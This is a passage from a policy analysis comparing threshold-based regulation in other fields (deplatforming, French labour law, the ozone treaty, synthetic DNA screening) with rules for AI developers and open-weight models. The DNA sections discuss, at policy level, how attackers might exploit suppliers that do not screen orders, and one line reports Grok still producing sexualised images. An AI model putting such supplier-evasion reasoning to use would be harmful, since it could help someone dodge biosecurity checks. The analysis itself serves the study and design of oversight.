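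A ban seems to work less well when its targets already use several similar sites. Parler, a small social network popular on the American right, went offline in January 2021 after its technology suppliers dropped it. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, used panels that record people's computer and phone activity. Parler's users became 11 to 16 percentage points more likely to visit another fringe site on a given day, and their total activity on such sites did not fall.

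Parler's users lost little by moving, because its rivals offered a similar service and had many of the same users. Someone who leaves Reddit, however, loses access to millions of readers.

### Companies that stop growing at the threshold

A threshold can also change the size of the companies around it. In France, companies with 50 or more employees must follow many additional labour laws, including requirements to set up a works council and share profits with staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that the number of companies drops sharply at 50 employees. In 2000, roughly 400 manufacturing companies had 49 employees and only about 160 had 50. Economists call this clustering just below a threshold "bunching".

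Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost companies about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Workers lost most, because productive companies stayed too small and wages adjusted slowly. Small companies gained most, because they faced less competition for staff. This is the reverse of the usual worry that regulation protects large companies from small rivals.

How much companies bunch just below a threshold depends on what they save by staying there and what they give up. Suppose an AI developer with $490 million in revenue would have to spend $2 million a year on audits and reports if it were covered. The developer would be unlikely to turn away $50 million of new business to avoid that, so a revenue threshold should cause little bunching unless the duties become much more expensive.

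A compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵, about 6% less, and probably lose very little performance. It could make up for the loss by using more compute at inference. No one has yet shown that AI developers do this, and there are so few training runs near the threshold that a cluster just below it would be hard to recognise.

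### What carries over to AI

The table compares the cases by how far activity moved and what made moving difficult.

| Case | Threshold | What moved | What made moving difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas reporting | 25,000 tonnes a year | Unmeasured, but reporting alone gives little reason to move | Building a new site |
| Smog rules | About 100 tons a year in cleaner counties, with closer enforcement of large plants | 26–45% fewer new plants in strict counties | Building a plant and finding customers |
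| California's carbon market | 25,000 tonnes a year | Constrained companies emitted 29% more in other states | Finding spare capacity elsewhere |
| Mortgage lending | Stricter rules for banks than for other lenders | Shadow banks' share nearly doubled | Finding money to lend and buyers for the loans |
| Bans on Reddit | None, since Reddit chose whom to ban | Smaller and sometimes more hostile communities | Losing most of the audience |
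| French labour law | 50 employees | Many companies stopped at 49 | Giving up growth |

The partial rules did best where a few actors caused most of the harm and could not easily shift their activity to someone else. Concentration alone was not enough in California, where the large plants were easy to identify but some of their emissions still moved to other states because their owners had idle plants there.

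A refinery can take on only so much extra work, but any number of people can download and use the same open-weight model. Copying even a very large model takes hours, whereas displacement in the older industries took years because people had to build factories, raise money or gather a new audience. The values of d measured in those industries are therefore probably too low for fraud, abusive images and other misuse that a downloaded model can support.

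Reddit's bans worked partly because trolls and propagandists want readers, and most readers stayed behind. Someone who wants a model to write malicious code or explain a laboratory method doesn't need an audience. Parler is a better guide to this kind of misuse, since its users easily moved to close substitutes.

Some AI harms depend on reaching an audience, so duties on large platforms can limit them whichever model produced the material. People running an influence campaign can write articles with a downloaded model, but they still have to publish them where others will see them. Someone who makes a sexual image to humiliate a person in public also has to share it where others will see it. Platform duties would do nothing about images that people keep to themselves.

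Dangers that require huge amounts of computing power fit the older comparisons much better. A developer can't quickly move a programme of automated AI research that runs on hundreds of thousands of chips unless somebody already has a spare data centre of that size. Bartram and colleagues found the same constraint in California. A rule would therefore need to bind the few other companies and governments with that much capacity, not thousands of small developers.

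Thresholds also need to move in the right direction. The Digital Services Act sets its threshold at a tenth of the EU's population and requires the Commission to adjust the number of users when the population changes by 5% or more. Congress raised the threshold for banks after years of lobbying. The FRONTIER Act would likewise allow its threshold to move only upward, even though cheaper training is a reason to lower a compute threshold. A legislature might accept a lower threshold more readily if the duties on the smallest developers it covered were very light.

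Light duties for smaller developers would also make displacement measurable. The study of California's carbon market was possible only because plants in other states also had to report their emissions, although no carbon price applied to them. No comparable data source exists for AI. If smaller developers and the companies that host their models had to report serious misuse in a standard form, researchers could check whether misuse of those models rose after a new rule took effect for the largest developers.

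## Rules on a few suppliers: ozone-depleting chemicals and synthetic DNA

A rule can affect millions of people without binding any of them if they all depend on a few suppliers. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, by limiting production of certain chemicals, and some now want to take the same approach to synthetic DNA. A rule on the largest AI developers would have a similar reach if everyone else depended on those developers' models.

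### How the ozone treaty reached refrigerators

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are artificial gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In the upper atmosphere they destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Ozone loss is an additive harm, because each extra tonne of CFCs does a little more damage.

Few companies made these gases. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, describe the American company DuPont as the world's dominant producer, alongside a few others. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) lists the companies that reported their output and gives yearly totals for one of the gases, CFC-11, back to 1931.

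In 1987, 46 countries adopted the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to end almost all production by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. The treaty limits each country's production and consumption, defining consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A government could therefore check compliance at a few factories and at the border, without inspecting the refrigerators and other products that used CFCs.

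The treaty affected ordinary users through prices. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported that manufacturers expected CFCs to become more expensive, raising the prices of refrigerators and computers. An industry group estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $1 billion or more by the end of the century.

The leading producers came to support the treaty partly because they expected to profit from it. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how companies such as DuPont and Britain's ICI first opposed binding international rules, then backed them and raced to sell substitutes. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, CFCs were becoming less profitable anyway. C2ES (2015), an American climate think tank, explains that a few multinationals initially held the patents for making HFCs, one group of substitutes. Companies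 elsewhere later developed their own processes, and international funding helped pay for a plant in China.

Customers who switched from CFCs to HFCs stopped damaging the ozone layer, although HFCs warm the climate. In AI, the substitute can be more dangerous than the original, because an open-weight model may have no working safeguards.

### The illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

Emissions of CFC-11 began to rise unexpectedly in 2013, three years after the treaty's last general deadline. The gas has no natural source, so somebody had to be releasing it.

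Scientists found much of it without help from the people responsible. Monitoring stations on the Japanese island of Hateruma and at Gosan in South Korea recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them (Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*). The spikes grew after 2012, while stations outside Asia picked up signs of falling emissions in their own regions. The researchers used weather data to simulate how the plumes had travelled, and traced them mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei and the surrounding area (Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*).

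Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This was 40% to 60% of the global increase, which implies that another 5,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year came from places the scientists could not identify. Some of the researchers acknowledged in The Conversation (2019) that the monitoring network has large gaps.

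The extra gas probably came from new production. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* says the study could not determine which industry was responsible, but campaigners and journalists had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants. By 2019 the region's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below the 2008–2012 average of 7,200, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021). The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, though it doesn't show how much each contributed.

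The treaty survived this breach because the harm adds up tonne by tonne. Five years of emissions at 7,000 tonnes above the earlier level would add 35,000 tonnes of a gas that stays in the air for decades. But the breach did not undo other countries' reductions, and closing the plants stopped the damage from growing. If a single illegal tonne could have destroyed the ozone layer, the treaty would have failed in 2013, six years before the source was traced.

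The treaty also did not exempt small producers. It binds whole countries, so the Chinese government had to stop illegal production at plants of any size. A law that covers only the largest AI developers would let small developers do what it forbids the largest to do. The ozone case is therefore good evidence for concentrating enforcement on a few suppliers, but much weaker evidence for exempting the rest.

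### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Biologists routinely send DNA sequences to companies that make the DNA to order. In 2002 American scientists reported making live poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without a natural sample. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), a few companies then developed ways to check their orders, well before any government asked them to.

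In 2009 five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common procedure. Software compares each order with databases of genetic sequences, including those of regulated pathogens. If it finds a worrying match, an expert decides whether to accept the order, reject it or ask for further checks on the customer. The supplier also checks customers' names against government lists and keeps its records for eight years so that investigators can trace an order later. Under all the newer standards compared in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, suppliers should verify every customer's identity and confirm that anyone ordering a "sequence of concern" has a legitimate use for it.

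Checking the sequence is cheap, but checking the customer can take a lot of staff time. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from an American think tank, cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate.

The team behind the strategy and its research partners assessed more than 200 other points at which governments could make a biological attack harder, from pipettes to safety cabinets. They found none as promising as synthetic DNA, because an order for it shows both who is buying and what they want to make.

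### What 80% of the market means

The consortium's five founders said in 2009 that they represented about 80% of the world's capacity to make genes (ATUM, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*). There were only 40 to 50 gene synthesis companies worldwide at the time, according to the trade magazine GEN. By 2025 the consortium had 40 members from ten countries (Diggans 2025, *Protecting DNA Data Storage*), and its description of itself, reproduced by SynBioBeta, still gives its share as about 80%. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that this figure comes from the consortium itself, and that nobody knows how much of the synthetic DNA sold commercially is screened.

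By number of companies, however, only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, about a tenth, have screening that outsiders can identify, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Big Think, using the same survey, reports that 16 companies definitely do not screen and the practices of more than 600 are unknown. Some of those 600 may screen without advertising it, and many make only short pieces of DNA. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, 33% of them in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU.

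Both descriptions can be accurate, because the largest suppliers are the most likely to screen. But one order from a tiny supplier could be enough for a biological attack, so covering 80% of capacity is less reassuring than it would be if the danger grew with the amount of DNA sold.

Experts disagree about how much protection partial screening gives. Zakaria and colleagues think attackers can exploit whichever combination of country and supplier has the weakest checks, so that combination determines how safe everyone is. IFP replies that this overlooks deterrence. If attackers don't know which suppliers screen, they risk a police investigation with every order and may decide not to try.

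This reply depends heavily on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen. Suppose screening catches 90% of dangerous orders and an attacker picks a supplier at random. The chance of getting caught is 72% if 80% of suppliers screen, and 9% if 10% do. If the attacker instead knows of a supplier that doesn't screen, the chance is zero in both cases. IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of the suppliers that screen. That advice is hard to reconcile with certification schemes, since honest customers need to know which suppliers qualify.

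IFP's main analogy is LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is only partly convincing because car thieves usually steal more than once. A thief who takes 50 cars has about a 64% chance of taking at least one with a transmitter, but someone who needs to succeed only once faces a 2% risk.

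IFP's own model gives less reason for optimism than the analogy does. In the model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly only above 50% to 60%. IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030, which is much harder to achieve than covering 80% of capacity. It also reports that, in repeated tests, current screening has been inadequate against determined buyers.

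### The rules in 2026

Screening has been largely voluntary for two decades, though that is starting to change. It costs money, and a supplier that skips it can offer lower prices and faster delivery. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that suppliers' main legal risk in most countries comes from export law, which penalises them only for sending dangerous material abroad without a licence.

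| Place | Measure | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy | Buyers with federal life-science funding, who must use certified suppliers | Issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
| United States | Bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Suppliers, including those with only private customers | Before Congress |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | In use, with compulsory screening a stated priority |
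| European Union | Biotech Act | Suppliers and makers of DNA-printing machines | Proposed in December 2025 and still under consideration in mid-2026 |

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that under the American policy, certified suppliers must use screening systems that the standards agency NIST has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the suppliers, whereas the 2024 framework let them attest to their own compliance. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

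This policy puts pressure on suppliers through their customers. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 report that federally funded researchers made up a very large share of American buyers of gene-length DNA, so few large suppliers would want to lose them. The policy can also affect suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Hopkins (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026) thinks the economic incentive of access to the American market, rather than diplomacy, may spread screening to other countries.

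However, an extremist who buys synthetic DNA is unlikely to be using a federal grant. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI notes that they don't have to, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Congress could close this gap. S. 3741 would require binding regulations within a year of becoming law, according to Congress Docket. H.R. 10197 has been with a House committee since August (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)).

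Compulsory screening looks worth its cost if the estimates are even roughly right. IFP cites an analysis for the UK that found £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. Any such estimate depends heavily on how likely a pandemic from synthetic DNA is, and no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

Screening also leaves other routes open. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Science that some ways of altering a pathogen don't require DNA made from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of the article). She supports screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help in the next pandemic whatever its cause.

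### When laboratories print their own DNA

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so its owner no longer has to order each sequence. About 200 companies sell gene-length pieces of DNA today. If 1,000 laboratories bought a synthesiser, that would add 1,000 places able to make DNA. Current machines can't do everything those companies can, but they are improving.

Regulators can respond by moving one step up the supply chain to the companies that make the machines, because there are few of them. In *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, Rossa counted nine in April 2026, some with products still in development. Under the new American policy, a machine must not run a job unless a verified screening system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use.

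The policy applies only to new machines. 王 reports that it encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back the many machines already in laboratories but does not require them to. Those older machines resemble open-weight models downloaded before a law took effect, except that they need fresh chemicals, cannot be copied quickly, and will eventually break down.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

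Rules on a few suppliers work best when others can't easily supply the same thing, outsiders can see violations, and someone can stop a violation before it does too much damage. The table compares ozone-depleting chemicals and synthetic DNA with closed AI services and published model weights.

| Condition | CFCs | Synthetic DNA | Closed AI services | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply is hard to replicate | Mostly, though illegal plants appeared | For now, but benchtop machines weaken this | For months after a leading model appears | Hard to train, very easy to copy |
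| Outsiders can see a breach | Yes, though it took years | Seldom | Partly | They can see publication but seldom misuse |
| Someone can stop a breach in time | Yes | Perhaps not, if one order is enough | Usually, by blocking users or withdrawing the model | No |

Closed services meet the first condition only for the six to eight months that open-weight models take to catch up in general ability. After that, until the developer releases a better model, its customers can run a comparable one themselves, as if CFC buyers could make the gas at home.

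Outsiders can detect some breaches at closed services. With only ordinary access to the service, Reuters reporters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images, much as the station at Gosan detected CFC-11 without any factory's cooperation. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model that way, so a law that relies on developers' own reports lacks the independent check that monitoring stations provide for the ozone treaty. Independent access for evaluators would be the nearest substitute.

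Closed services meet the third condition best. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, nobody could keep using them. Withdrawing a model can't undo a past attack, but for additive harms such as fraud, it stops the total from growing, as closing the illegal plants did.

The supply of leading open-weight models is concentrated until the weights are published. A handful of companies train nearly all of these models, and the companies are about as easy to identify as the CFC makers were. Their releases are also public. A rule requiring a safety test before release could therefore work much like a limit on CFC production, if its threshold were low enough and the companies' home governments enforced it.

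Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people who have a copy no longer need the developer. By contrast, foam makers needed more CFC-11 for every batch, and a laboratory needs new DNA for every new design, so tighter rules on suppliers can still affect what these buyers do next. The only suppliers that people with the weights may still depend on are companies that rent out computers, and only while the model is too large to run at home.

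The limits of AI rules strengthen the case for regulating DNA suppliers to prevent biological attacks, because suppliers' checks work whichever AI model the attacker used. But those checks may come too late, since IFP's target date for widespread DNA screening is 2030 and several generations of downloadable models will probably be released before then.
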